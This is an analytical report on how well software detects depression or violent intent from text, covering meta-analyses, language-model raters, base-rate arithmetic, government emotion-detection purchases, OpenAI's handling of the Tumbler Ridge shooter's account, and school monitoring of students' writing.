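Researchers have used very different methods to decide which writers in a depression-detection study count as depressed. Many of the largest datasets rely on users' own statements. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes one built by searching Reddit for statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression" and collecting the full posting histories of 9,921 users who had made one. The comparison group was 107,316 similarly active users from forums unrelated to mental health. Some of the self-reported users may have recovered years ago, and the comparison group surely includes people with depression who have never mentioned it. Unless researchers remove the posts about mental health, a classifier can also score well just by detecting who discusses the subject.

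Forum membership is weaker evidence, because relatives and curious visitors post in depression forums too. *ReDepress* (2025) therefore required both a post in the depression forum and a statement of diagnosis, and used two language models to remove false matches. Such checks are worthwhile because self-report labels can be wrong. *WPG-MoE* (2026) audited a large Chinese dataset and had to correct errors in these labels before running its experiments.

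Other projects ask annotators to judge each post, or search for keywords. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (2026) mentions a dataset labelled by searching for words such as "depression" and "anxiety". Fisher and colleagues call this kind of labelling circular, because it uses the same text to define depression and to predict it. A program that searched for the same words would get a perfect score on the keyword dataset, even if none of the people it flagged were ill.

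Annotators judge posts better than a keyword search does, but they have to guess from a single post how its writer has been over two weeks. *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines DepSeverity, a set of 3,553 Reddit posts that annotators sorted into minimum, mild, moderate and severe depression. One text appears twice, labelled minimum in one place and severe in the other. None of the posts came from a depression forum, and only 3 of the 56 "severe" posts in the test portion mention self-harm.

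Questionnaires and clinical interviews provide evidence from outside the text. The most common questionnaire in this field is the PHQ, on which people rate how often they have had each of eight or nine symptoms in the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). A total of 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen, but it isn't a diagnosis, because something other than depression may explain the symptoms. Interviews are expensive, so studies that use them tend to be small.

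Results can also depend on whether a study measures depression by symptom scores or by diagnosis. In *Neural correlates of depression-related smartphone language use in adolescents*, teenagers with higher symptom scores used more first-person pronouns on their phones (p = 0.006), but the link with diagnosed major depression was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). The sample may have been too small to detect that link, since the estimated difference was not negligible.

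### Three meta-analyses

Fisher and colleagues combined 50 independent studies in a meta-analysis. They included only studies that established depression independently of the text, and excluded those that relied solely on social media. The weighted averages were 0.80 for accuracy, 0.78 for precision and 0.76 for recall. Balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and specificity, averaged 0.71. Few studies reported every measure, so these averages come from different, overlapping sets of 16 to 43 studies.

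Balanced accuracy is probably the best guide to what a monitoring system could do, since plain accuracy can be high simply because few people are depressed. One study in the review (de Hond et al., 2024) analysed emails from cancer patients to their care teams. Only 127 of 4,070 cases had a recorded depression diagnosis, so a program that always answered "not depressed" would have been about 97% accurate. The study's software was 92.5% accurate and found 13% of the depressed patients.

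Accuracy also varied with the source of the text, averaging 0.84 for structured clinical interviews, 0.79 for messages and chats (five studies) and 0.70 for conversations with therapists (only two studies). Fisher and colleagues suggest that direct questions about mood draw out clearer signs of depression. Most of the text that employers and schools monitor was not written in answer to such questions.

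In *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning*, Phiri, Makowa and colleagues (2025) converted the results of 36 social media studies to correlations between the software's output and the depression label. The average was 0.630, which is large by the usual convention (above 0.5). But the 16 studies that used a validated questionnaire or diagnostic criteria averaged 0.472, while the 20 that relied on self-declared diagnoses or didn't explain their labels averaged 0.722. Circular labelling would produce this pattern, in which the software does best where the labels are weakest. Results were also much better on public platforms (0.674) than on private ones (0.368), but only five studies covered private platforms, and this gap may partly reflect the same difference in labels.

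In *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) accepted only clinicians' diagnoses and the PHQ-9 questionnaire as labels for depression. This ruled out 253 of the 451 articles they set out to check in full. They included 15 models from 11 studies and found an average correlation of 0.605. The average was 0.688 for models with clinicians' labels and 0.500 for models with questionnaire labels.

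The models with clinicians' labels may have performed better because of the type of text they analysed, although Zhang and colleagues lean towards crediting the labels. In their table, seven of the eight models with clinicians' labels analysed transcribed speech, mostly from interviews, while all seven with questionnaire labels analysed written material such as messages and posts. The data can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text. For monitoring writing, 0.500 is probably the more relevant figure.

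Several of the clinical studies also tested an easy distinction, between diagnosed patients and healthy volunteers. When Oh and colleagues (2024) compared depressed patients with people who had other psychiatric illnesses, their software identified 96% of the depressed patients but correctly ruled out depression in only 25% of the others. The 25% is very uncertain because the comparison group had only 17 people. Still, the harder distinction matters because a school or employer monitors people with anxiety, grief and insomnia as well as healthy people.

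### How far to trust the averages

Results differed far more between studies than chance would explain. A common measure of this heterogeneity is I², the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than sampling error. It was 98.4% for accuracy in Fisher's analysis, 86% in Zhang's and over 99.9% in Phiri's. Fisher and colleagues tested language, type of model, sample size and other factors, but only the source of the text helped explain the differences, and it accounted for less than 14% of the variation.

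With differences this large, the average is a poor forecast for any particular product. Zhang and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.498 to 0.693 for the average correlation, but a 95% prediction interval of 0.140 to 0.851 for the result of a new study. A school that buys this type of software could therefore get a product that is nearly useless or one that is very good.

A separate problem is risk of bias, meaning that flaws in how a study chose its participants, labelled them, tested its model or reported the results may have skewed the result in one direction. Zhang and colleagues rated 7 of their 15 models as low risk, 6 as unclear and 2 as high. Phiri and colleagues did not rate their studies, because they lacked suitable guidelines. When a study had tried several models, all three reviews generally used the best-performing one. Some of these models probably scored well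 partly by chance on their particular test data, so the averages are likely to be somewhat too high.

Leakage can inflate scores further. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) explains that this usually happens when researchers cut interviews into pieces and split them at random, which puts parts of the same person's interview in both the training and test data. The model can then recognise the person instead of the illness. DepSeverity has a related problem, because all of its posts also appear in an older dataset about stress. If a model is trained on the older dataset and tested on DepSeverity, every test post was already in its training data.

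The evidence also comes from a narrow range of sources, despite the number of publications. Of the 129 results in Fisher's wider review, 73 used the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus (DAIC) or data derived from it. The best-known part of this collection consists of 189 interviews conducted by an animated character that a person controlled from another room. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, a smaller review of screening tools, covers ten studies, but nearly 80% of their participants came from two sources: older Mandarin speakers at Chinese geriatric clinics, and English-speaking students who talked to a Romanian chatbot.

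### Asking a language model to rate depression

Most studies in these reviews trained a classifier for the task. An organisation starting today would more likely ask a general language model to rate the text. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, tested how much the rating depends on how the model is prompted.

Lin used 880 different model-based "raters" to score the 189 DAIC interviews, then compared their scores with the participants' own PHQ-8 answers. Each rater combined one of 11 open models with one of five sets of instructions, such as to fill in the PHQ-8 for the participant or to judge as an experienced psychiatrist. The raters also differed in whether they were given the whole conversation or only the participant's words, whether they answered in digits or letters, and whether they rated eight symptoms or gave a single overall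 rating. Lin used two methods to turn the answers into scores.

The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variation in the summed symptom scores, while stable differences between participants accounted for only 10.5%. All components involving the participant, including effects such as one model's tendency to rate a particular person high, made up 31% of the variation. The remaining 69% came from the raters alone. Half of the 880 raters flagged one participant as depressed, although that person had reported mild symptoms (a PHQ-8 score of 5, well below the threshold).

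Raters still disagreed after the bad ones were excluded. Lin measured quality by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a rater scores a randomly chosen depressed person higher than a randomly chosen person who isn't depressed. Random guessing would get 0.5. Two randomly chosen raters with AUCs of at least 0.70 disagreed on an average of 40% of the participants.

The main reason is that AUC measures only how well a rater ranks people, while an alert depends on whether a person's score passes a limit. In their typical set-ups, the models Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had almost identical AUCs (0.81 and 0.80). Among 100 people like those in the study, 30 would screen positive on the questionnaire. Qwen would flag 24 of the 100 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. Even reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at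 all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

Local data can correct much of this. Lin used questionnaire answers from 40 participants to reset each rater's limit so that it flagged about the right number of people. Accuracy on the remaining participants rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20%. The remaining disagreement is harder to remove because the raters rank people differently. Two clinics using different models could each refer the right number of patients but select different people.

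Lin repeated the main analysis on 86 new interviews, and the raters again disagreed on 40% of participants. However, the models had at most 21 billion parameters, and Lin did not let them reason before answering. The larger models in the study ranked people better and their limits varied less, so the best current models would probably do better than these. But the larger models were no better calibrated (their scores were no closer to the right level), so Lin's results give no reason to expect the problem to disappear.

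The scores may also reflect more than depression. They tracked symptoms of post-traumatic stress as closely as symptoms of depression. The two were so strongly correlated in these participants (0.84) that the data can't show whether the models could tell them apart. People who talked more were also more likely to be flagged than their questionnaire answers would predict.

### New platforms and different groups

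Emotion classifiers do worse on datasets they weren't trained on, and depression classifiers may have the same problem. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained classifiers to sort posts into depression, anxiety, stress and normal. The AUC was about 0.98 on held-out posts from the same collection. It fell to between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit comments for the three models that had a fair test, and to about 0.60 on tweets.

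Some of this apparent failure to transfer may come from the labels, whose meaning changed along with the platform. Pall and Yadav had no depression labels for the new texts, so they relabelled existing emotion datasets, including GoEmotions. Sadness, grief, remorse and disappointment became "depression", and anger became "stress". A classifier that correctly declined to call a disappointed comment depressed would therefore be marked wrong. A fourth model had already learned from GoEmotions comments before this training, and its AUC on them still fell to 0.70, which suggests that the unfamiliar platform was not the only problem. The training posts were also six to nine times longer than the new texts.

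The average AUC rose substantially, by 0.216, after Pall and Yadav trained the models further on just 10% of the new texts (625 Reddit comments or 286 tweets). Doing the same for real depression screening would require several hundred local people who agreed to complete a questionnaire or an interview.

Transfer between groups of people is a more serious concern, because a single school or company contains many groups. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) studied the Facebook posts of 868 Americans who had completed the PHQ-9, with equal numbers of Black and White participants matched on age and gender. Earlier research had repeatedly linked depression to frequent use of "I", "me" and "my", but Rai and colleagues found this link only among the White participants. The same was true of words about worthlessness, self-criticism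 and feeling like an outsider.

Their prediction models had the same weakness. A model trained on White participants' posts produced scores that correlated with depression severity at 0.392 for other White participants and 0.132 for Black participants. Training on Black participants' posts instead did not improve predictions for Black participants. The correlation for them was 0.126, oddly lower than the 0.204 for White participants.

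Rai and colleagues suggested that depression may not show in the language of Black Americans, or that it may show in features they did not measure. Two replies disputed the first explanation. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, pointed out that Facebook posts are public, and that people who face prejudice have good reason to keep signs of mental illness to private conversations. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, argued that the models were too weak to support the conclusion. Wang also noted that a model would normally do better on the group it was trained on, so the opposite result needs an explanation, and Rai and colleagues' paper did not give enough detail to find one.

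Both objections are reasonable, and they limit what the study shows about depression. They do less to ease concerns about monitoring, which has to work with the text people produce. If a group keeps its distress out of the messages a system can read, the system will miss it, whatever the reason.

*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) compared GPT-4o-mini with an older trained classifier on the DAIC interviews. GPT-4o-mini did better, particularly for Hispanic participants, but differences by race remained. Neither an instruction to treat everyone equally nor more worked examples reliably reduced them. But the data contain only nine depressed African American participants and three depressed Hispanic participants. Missing one more of the three Hispanic participants would lower recall for that group by 33 percentage points, so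 the study can't measure these gaps with any precision.

### How many alerts would be right

Suppose that a system really does perform about as well as the averages. Its precision still depends on the base rate:

Precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The first term is the share of all people who are depressed and get flagged. The second term in the denominator is the share who are not depressed and get flagged anyway. With Fisher's average recall of 0.76 and an assumed specificity of 0.80, 10,000 people would produce these results:

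| Base rate | People with the condition | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 3,800 | 1,000 | 79% |
| 5% | 500 | 380 | 1,900 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 8 | about 2,000 | 0.4% |

The first row resembles a typical research dataset. In the median model in Zhang's review, half of the participants were depressed. One of the three datasets in *WPG-MoE* consists of 1,218 depressed Twitter users and 1,273 others. *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection* (2025) describes a test set with 1,566 tweets of each kind, all of which the annotators had felt confident about. So a precision of 0.78 in published studies depends as much on who was in the sample as on the software.

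The second row is closer to a search for a current depressive disorder in an ordinary population. The system finds 380 of the 500 depressed people, misses 120, and sends 1,900 alerts about people who aren't depressed. The alerts are informative, since a flagged person has a 17% chance of being depressed, compared with 5% in the whole population and under 2% among people who aren't flagged. But an operator who assumes every flagged person is depressed will be wrong five times out of six.

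A specificity of 0.80 may well be too high. An average recall of 0.76 and an average balanced accuracy of 0.71 would imply a specificity of 0.66, although the averages come from different sets of studies, so combining them isn't strictly valid. At 0.66, the second row would have 3,230 false alerts, and precision would fall to about 11%.

Real studies with few depressed participants point the same way. In Zhang's table, the model with the lowest base rate (9.2% of 749 people) had a recall of 0.57 and a specificity of 0.77, which implies a precision of about 20%. For the cancer patients' emails, recall and F1 together imply about 7%. (Fisher's table prints 0.925 for precision there, which looks like the accuracy figure repeated by mistake.)

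Precision is higher when the software screens for something more common. Tuck and colleagues cite surveys in which 18.5% of American adults and 35.5% of North American college students had recent depressive symptoms. At those rates, the same software would reach a precision of about 46% for the adults and 68% for the students, but many of the people it correctly identified would have symptoms without having a disorder.

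The third row illustrates the search for something rare, such as a suicide attempt in the near future. The 0.1% is an invented figure, and the right one depends on the group and on how far ahead one looks. To make even half of the alerts correct at that rate with the same recall, the system would need a specificity of about 99.9%. At a base rate of 5%, it would need 96%.

### The case for a cheap first screen

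Supporters of screening can accept this arithmetic because medicine often uses a rough, inexpensive test to decide who should have a better one. Gulino and Petrucci argue that in prevention, missing a case is worse than a false alarm. There is also a need for screening. Phiri and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70% of people avoid seeking professional help in the early phase of depression. If an alert only triggers a private message offering a questionnaire, most of the 1,900 people who get it by mistake will lose only a few seconds.

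A second test would also remove many of the errors. Suppose all 2,280 flagged people take a questionnaire that correctly identifies 85% of those who are depressed and 85% of those who are not (illustrative figures), and that its mistakes are unrelated to the software's. The people still flagged would be 323 who are depressed and 285 who are not, for a precision of 53%. In practice, the mistakes are probably related, since someone who sounds depressed because of a bereavement may well score high on the questionnaire too.

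The argument gets weaker as the follow-up takes more staff time or becomes harder to refuse. If a counsellor spends 20 minutes with each flagged person, the false alerts alone take up about 630 hours. If the alert goes to a manager or a parent, the person loses control over who knows, even if the tone is kind.

Instead of screening text, an organisation could offer everybody the PHQ-8, an eight-question form that doesn't require anyone to read private messages. In Lin's study, adding the models' ratings to 40 completed questionnaires only slightly improved the estimate of how common depression was. Text screening could add most by finding people who would never fill in a form, but they are also the least likely to have agreed to the screening. This use is therefore hard to reconcile with the condition that screening be voluntary.

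Suicide screening, which some schools and social platforms already run, has the lowest base rate and the most harmful misses. Two thousand unnecessary helpline messages may be acceptable if they help reach eight people in danger, but two thousand unnecessary police visits would not be. Screening can also miss people because they often only hint at their distress. De Freitas mentions earlier research in which many apps responded more appropriately to "I want to cut myself" than to "I just want to suffer". A counsellor who assumes that no alert means no danger could overlook a pupil who writes something like the second message.

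All three meta-analyses measured how well predictions matched a depression label, which doesn't show whether text screening leads to earlier treatment or faster recovery. Testing that would require a trial that randomly assigned consenting people, or whole schools or clinics, to text screening, a questionnaire for everyone or the usual arrangements. The trial would then compare symptoms, treatment and suicide attempts over the following months. Even accurate software might not improve these outcomes if the people it identified had to wait six months for an appointment.

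## Can emotional language identify a dangerous person?

Judging someone dangerous from an angry message requires inferring that the words reflect real hostility, that the writer intends to hurt somebody, and that the writer will act on that intention.

Inferring feelings from words is unreliable, since software and human readers both sometimes see anger that the writer didn't feel. Inferring intention from hostility is even less reliable, because almost everyone gets angry and very few people plan to injure anyone. Anger at a landlord or an immigration policy usually leads to a complaint, a vote or nothing. Someone who has decided to attack may write calmly, asking about opening hours or train times. Many people who form an intention to attack never act on it, because they calm down, lose the opportunity or get help.

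Suppose software labels 10,000 people as hostile, and 60% of them are. If 1% of the hostile people intend violence, and 5% of those who intend it act, the group contains three future attackers. If the software had been right about all 10,000, there would be five. These percentages are invented, but they show why better emotion recognition would help so little. Most of the uncertainty is about which hostile people intend violence and which of those will act.

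### Threats and tone

An explicit threat differs from angry language because the writer states an intention. "I'm going to shoot you on Friday" may be a crime in itself, and it frightens the recipient whatever the writer felt. It also gives police far more to check than an angry tone does, such as whether the writer owns a gun or lives near the target.

How strongly a message suggests that its writer is dangerous depends on how much more often dangerous people write such messages than harmless people do. Suppose that one person in a million is planning an attack, and that in a given month 80% of planners and 20% of everyone else write something angry. Planners are then four times as likely to write an angry message, so seeing one raises the odds that its writer is a planner from one in a million to four in a million. If 30% of planners and 0.01% of everyone else make an explicit threat, a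 threat multiplies the odds by 3,000, to about three in a thousand. Most people who make threats would still be harmless in this example, but police could reasonably look into them, which they couldn't do for the fifth of the population that writes something angry.

Software can misread threats too. A word list would flag "I could kill whoever booked this meeting", which isn't a threat, and miss "I know which bus your daughter takes", which may be a serious one but contains no violent or emotional words. A large language model given the surrounding chat would probably do much better, though its output still wouldn't show whether the writer meant it.

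Legislators have made a similar distinction between threats and tone. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a proposed law on social media and chatbots, defines content that incites violence as content that actively encourages or threatens a violent or destructive act and could lead someone to cause serious harm. Content does not meet the bill's separate definition of fomenting hatred just because it expresses dislike or gives offence.

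### What security agencies buy

US Customs and Border Protection is the best-documented buyer of emotion detection for security work. Records cited in 404 Media's *The A.I. Surveillance Tool DHS Uses to Detect 'Sentiment and Emotion'* show the agency spent about $3.4 million on software from the Australian company Fivecast between August 2019 and September 2022. The product, ONYX, can collect everything available from a social media account and map its connections. It also charts anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise over time.

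In a demonstration, Fivecast searched for phrases such as "civil war 2", which supporters of the far-right Boogaloo movement used, and then followed the accounts it found. One of its charts shows a target's anger and disgust peaking in early 2020. An analyst can't tell from such a chart whether the person was planning something or reacting to the news.

These records show that CBP bought software with an emotion function, but not that officers relied on the emotion charts or that a chart ever led to a search or a refusal of entry. CBP's account of the tool is also hard to reconcile with its paperwork. 404 Media's *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media* describes a CBP document that lists improved "vetting capabilities" among the purposes of ONYX, but CBP told the outlet that it doesn't use the tool for vetting or for processing travel applications.

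The claims about performance come from marketing. Fivecast's product page advertises the ability to "track shifts in sentiment and emotion" but gives no accuracy figure, and a 2026 Fivecast flyer still lists "Sentiment & Emotion" as a feature. The military news site SOFREP credits the company's combination of emotion detection and other tools with "an unmatched ability to predict and prevent threats". Supporting that claim would probably require following the people the software flagged, and a comparable group it didn't flag, to see who became violent.

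CBP has other tools of this kind. Tech Newsday's *Customs and Border Protection (CBP) utilizes AI-powered tool to monitor travelers* (2023) describes one, Babel X, which includes sentiment analysis and can link a traveller's name or email address to their social media activity and employment history. These travellers include US citizens and asylum seekers.

The clearest evidence that an agency wanted sentiment scores is a request to contractors from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), described in The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You're Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025). ICE asked contractors to find threats against its staff. It also asked them to rate social media sentiment as positive, neutral or negative, and to regularly report the total number of negative references to the agency. Contractors would use "psychological profiles" and other methods to look for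 signs that the people making threats had a "proclivity for violence". They would also supply the addresses, Social Security numbers and possible relatives of people whose posts were flagged. A nearly identical request in 2020 led to a $5.5 million contract.

Protecting staff from threats is a legitimate purpose, but counting negative posts does almost nothing to help. If ICE detains a popular local teacher, there will probably be many more negative posts that week, nearly all of them lawful criticism. The count measures the agency's unpopularity. If analysts use the "negative" label to choose whom to investigate, they will mostly investigate critics.

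Even tiny error rates matter when software scans billions of posts. ICE has a five-year, $5.7 million contract for Zignal Labs, a monitoring platform. Truthout reports that the platform's brochure advertises analyzing over 8 billion posts a day. At that volume, software that wrongly flagged one post in a million would produce 8,000 false alerts a day.

Little information about testing is public. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* examined the list of AI uses published by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent of both agencies, and found information about performance metrics for only 16% of the uses supplied by contractors. Tech Policy Press reports that DHS asked for compliance extensions for Fivecast ONYX and Babel.

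DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2025 lists a third CBP tool, a social media analysis system from NexisXplore, as in operation since January 2025, although its pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and operator training were still in progress. DHS classes the system as high-impact, which means that its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The inventory entry lists translation and image recognition but no emotion detection, and it requires an officer to check the results.

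### Employees as possible threats

Companies and government departments also use insider-threat software to look for employees who may steal data, sabotage systems or attack colleagues. The software typically combines records of what people do on their computers, such as unusual downloads, with other warning signs. Some systems add a score for the tone of an employee's messages, on the theory that resentful people are more likely to do harm. The trade association ASIS International similarly urges threat assessors to use sentiment analysis to interpret online content.

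The theory is plausible, but resentful emails have the same weakness as evidence that angry posts about ICE do, because many employees feel resentment after a pay freeze and few commit sabotage. If an employee copies 10,000 confidential files the night before resigning, that needs an explanation whatever the tone of their emails. A tone score may help an investigator decide which of two similar downloads to examine first. If the score alone is enough to start an investigation, investigators will mostly examine people with grievances, including those who complain about safety or harassment.

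Researchers often test insider-threat software on synthetic data because confirmed cases are scarce and organisations rarely publish them. The best-known collection, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains simulated employees and crimes. A program tested on such data can find only the connection between mood and sabotage that the data's designers built in.

A fair test of emotion scores would run the same detector with and without them on the same real messages, from writers it had not seen in training. If F1 rose from 0.80 to 0.82, for example, the scores would have helped a little. But if the labels came from readers, who are probably influenced by angry language themselves, the test wouldn't show that the scores help predict violence. Separate emotion scores may also add less to a large language model than they did to older classifiers, since the model already takes tone into account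 when it judges a whole message.

### Why violence is harder to predict than depression

Dangerous people are hard to identify mainly because they are rare. Screening for depression at a base rate of 5% gave about five false alerts for each correct one. If one person in a million is about to commit a serious attack, the same formula and error rates give roughly 260,000 false alerts for each correct one.

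Having few labelled cases also makes it hard to measure the software's accuracy. Depression researchers can give a questionnaire to several hundred people and expect dozens of positive results, but a violence researcher might have messages from only 20 known attackers. If the software flags 16 of those attackers, its measured recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of false alerts is below one in 100,000, a vendor would have to run the software on about 300,000 harmless people without a single false alert.

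The 20 attackers probably have little in common. A man who kills his former partner, a teenager who attacks a school and a political assassin may write very differently, so a pattern learned from one could be useless for identifying the others. Researchers also tend to collect attackers' messages after the attack, when they already know which sentences to look for.

Successful prevention also makes it hard to tell whether an alert was correct. If police visit someone after an alert and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one or the alert may have been wrong. Depression is easier to check, because a clinician can assess a flagged person the same week. An assessor can't confirm that someone will carry out an attack, but can find evidence of one, such as a weapon or a written plan.

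### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* gives these figures and reports she wounded more than two dozen others. She then killed herself, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic.

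OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, more than seven months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that an automated system had flagged the account for human reviewers, who considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the shooting (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*).

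*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, in which the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. The company has confirmed that staff considered a referral, according to CP24 (2026).

The software flagged conversations from the account that, in CIPPIC's description, involved scenarios of gun violence. Employees reviewed them, but OpenAI decided that the case did not meet its threshold for a referral. A better emotion classifier would have made no difference, because the reviewers already had the conversations. They had neither evidence of a plan nor a rule that allowed them to act without such evidence.

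A lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that Van Rootselaar acted out the attack dozens of times in exchanges with ChatGPT. If this is true, the decision looks worse, though how much worse depends on which exchanges the reviewers could see in June 2025. She also had a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. The ban therefore did not end her use of ChatGPT or the risk, and it may have made her harder to monitor.

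Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police might have found grounds to act and stopped it, or they might have found a teenager with disturbing fantasies and no offence to charge her with. A referral would at least have let them compare the conversations with whatever else they knew about her, which OpenAI couldn't do.

### What OpenAI and Canada changed

OpenAI loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the June 2025 account, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary dated this work to "several months ago", so at least some of it seems to have begun before the shooting. Her letter doesn't mention reviewing accounts banned under the old criteria. OpenAI also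 promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and periodic reviews of the limits in its automated systems.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the procedure after these changes. Classifiers, language models and blocklists flag possible violations, and trained reviewers read the surrounding conversation because automated systems may miss intent or nuance. More serious cases are investigated further using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk" to others, and the document does not list anger alone as a ground for referral.

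The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot covered by the bill would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Companies would also have to tell a new regulator what criteria, "if any", they use for notifying police and how many times they have done so. These provisions do not require a company to notify the police. If they had been in force in 2025, OpenAI's chatbot might have given Van Rootselaar a helpline number, but the company could still have decided not to notify the police.

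The bill is not yet law. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026) reports that committee testimony was almost over in early December and that amendments are due in the new year. British Columbia's attorney general wants the law soon but says it falls short of what the province asked for (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). Other critics worry instead about too much reporting. An opinion article in the Epoch Times argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will shape how companies act as intermediaries between users and the police.

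### The cost of a lower limit

OpenAI had already faced the opposite complaint. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the backlash when the company disclosed that it might report users who threatened others. After the shooting, OpenAI defended its earlier caution by arguing that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade their privacy (MobileSyrup, 2026). The argument was self-serving at the time, but the arithmetic supports part of it.

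OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. Suppose that 90 of them, or one in 10 million, are planning a serious attack. Three possible limits for an automated system might then give these results, with invented error rates:

| Limit | Recall | Specificity | Planners flagged (of 90) | Other people flagged | Others per planner |
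|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 99.999% | 45 | 9,000 | 200 |
| Medium | 70% | 99.99% | 63 | 90,000 | about 1,400 |
| Low | 90% | 99.9% | 81 | 900,000 | about 11,000 |

Moving from the high limit to the low one finds 36 more planners and flags 891,000 more people who aren't planning anything. Those wrongly flagged would include novelists, frightened victims of violence, teenagers with intrusive thoughts and people who are just furious. No police force could investigate everyone flagged, and investigators might miss the real planners.

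Human review makes a lower limit more practical. If reviewers at the medium limit cleared 99% of the harmless users and kept 90% of the planners, they would refer about 57 planners and 900 other people. That ratio may be acceptable if a referral leads to a careful check of existing records or a conversation with a trained officer. It is much harder to accept if a referral brings armed police to the person's house, which is also a risk when schools pass on alerts about pupils.

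The real numbers are unknown. OpenAI's report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists 10 emergency requests for user data, but these came from the authorities and were not referrals by the company. The notification counts in Bill C-34 would provide some of the missing numbers. To estimate false alarms, the regulator would also need to know what the police found in each case, which the bill's reporting provisions don't specifically require.

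## What happens when schools scan students' writing?

Schools in the United States scan students' writing for signs of both suicide and violence, often with a single product. School staff now take monitoring for granted, but many parents don't know about it. *Hand in Hand* (2025) reports national online surveys run from June to August 2025 by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group critical of the practice. In these surveys, 89% of 806 teachers and 87% of 1,030 high school students said their school monitors what students do online, but only 50% of 1,018 parents said so. The surveys' definition of monitoring also includes tracking logins and viewing students' screens live, so some of these schools may not search messages for signs of danger.

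### From a school account to an alert

*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies between February and June 2024. With most of the services, a school gives the company access to students' accounts or devices, software scans what students write and look up, and administrators get an alert with the student's name and the flagged content. Web filtering, which federal law requires, only blocks pages. The five best-known companies described their services as follows.

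| Company | How it reaches students' data | What it monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Bark | Browser extension, school accounts | Messages and documents, web activity |
| Gaggle | School accounts | Messages and documents, web activity |
| GoGuardian | Software on school devices, school accounts | Messages and documents, web activity |
| Lightspeed | Software on school devices, direct links to online services | Messages and documents, web activity, social media |
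| Securly | School accounts, public online content | Messages and documents, web activity, social media |

A company with access to a student's school account can read its emails even when the student signs in on the family computer. This may be partly why 29% of teachers at monitored schools told the Center for Democracy & Technology that the monitoring extends to students' personal devices. Software on the device or in the browser can also capture text that a student never sends.

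These products mostly look for types of content, such as self-harm, threats or bullying, rather than for emotions as such. The European Union's ban on emotion recognition in education is aimed at a different kind of system. A single phrase can trigger some alerts. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press (AP) investigation, describes a student in Lawrence, Kansas, whom Gaggle flagged for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health".

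Bark's method is better documented than most. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network trained on millions of posts that reviewers had checked. The network has categories for cyberbullying, violence, drugs, sexual content, hate speech, profanity, depression and self-harm. Only "depression" comes close to an emotional state. A severe self-harm alert requires a statement that suggests a recent or imminent suicide attempt or self-harm, so a calmly worded statement can trigger one.

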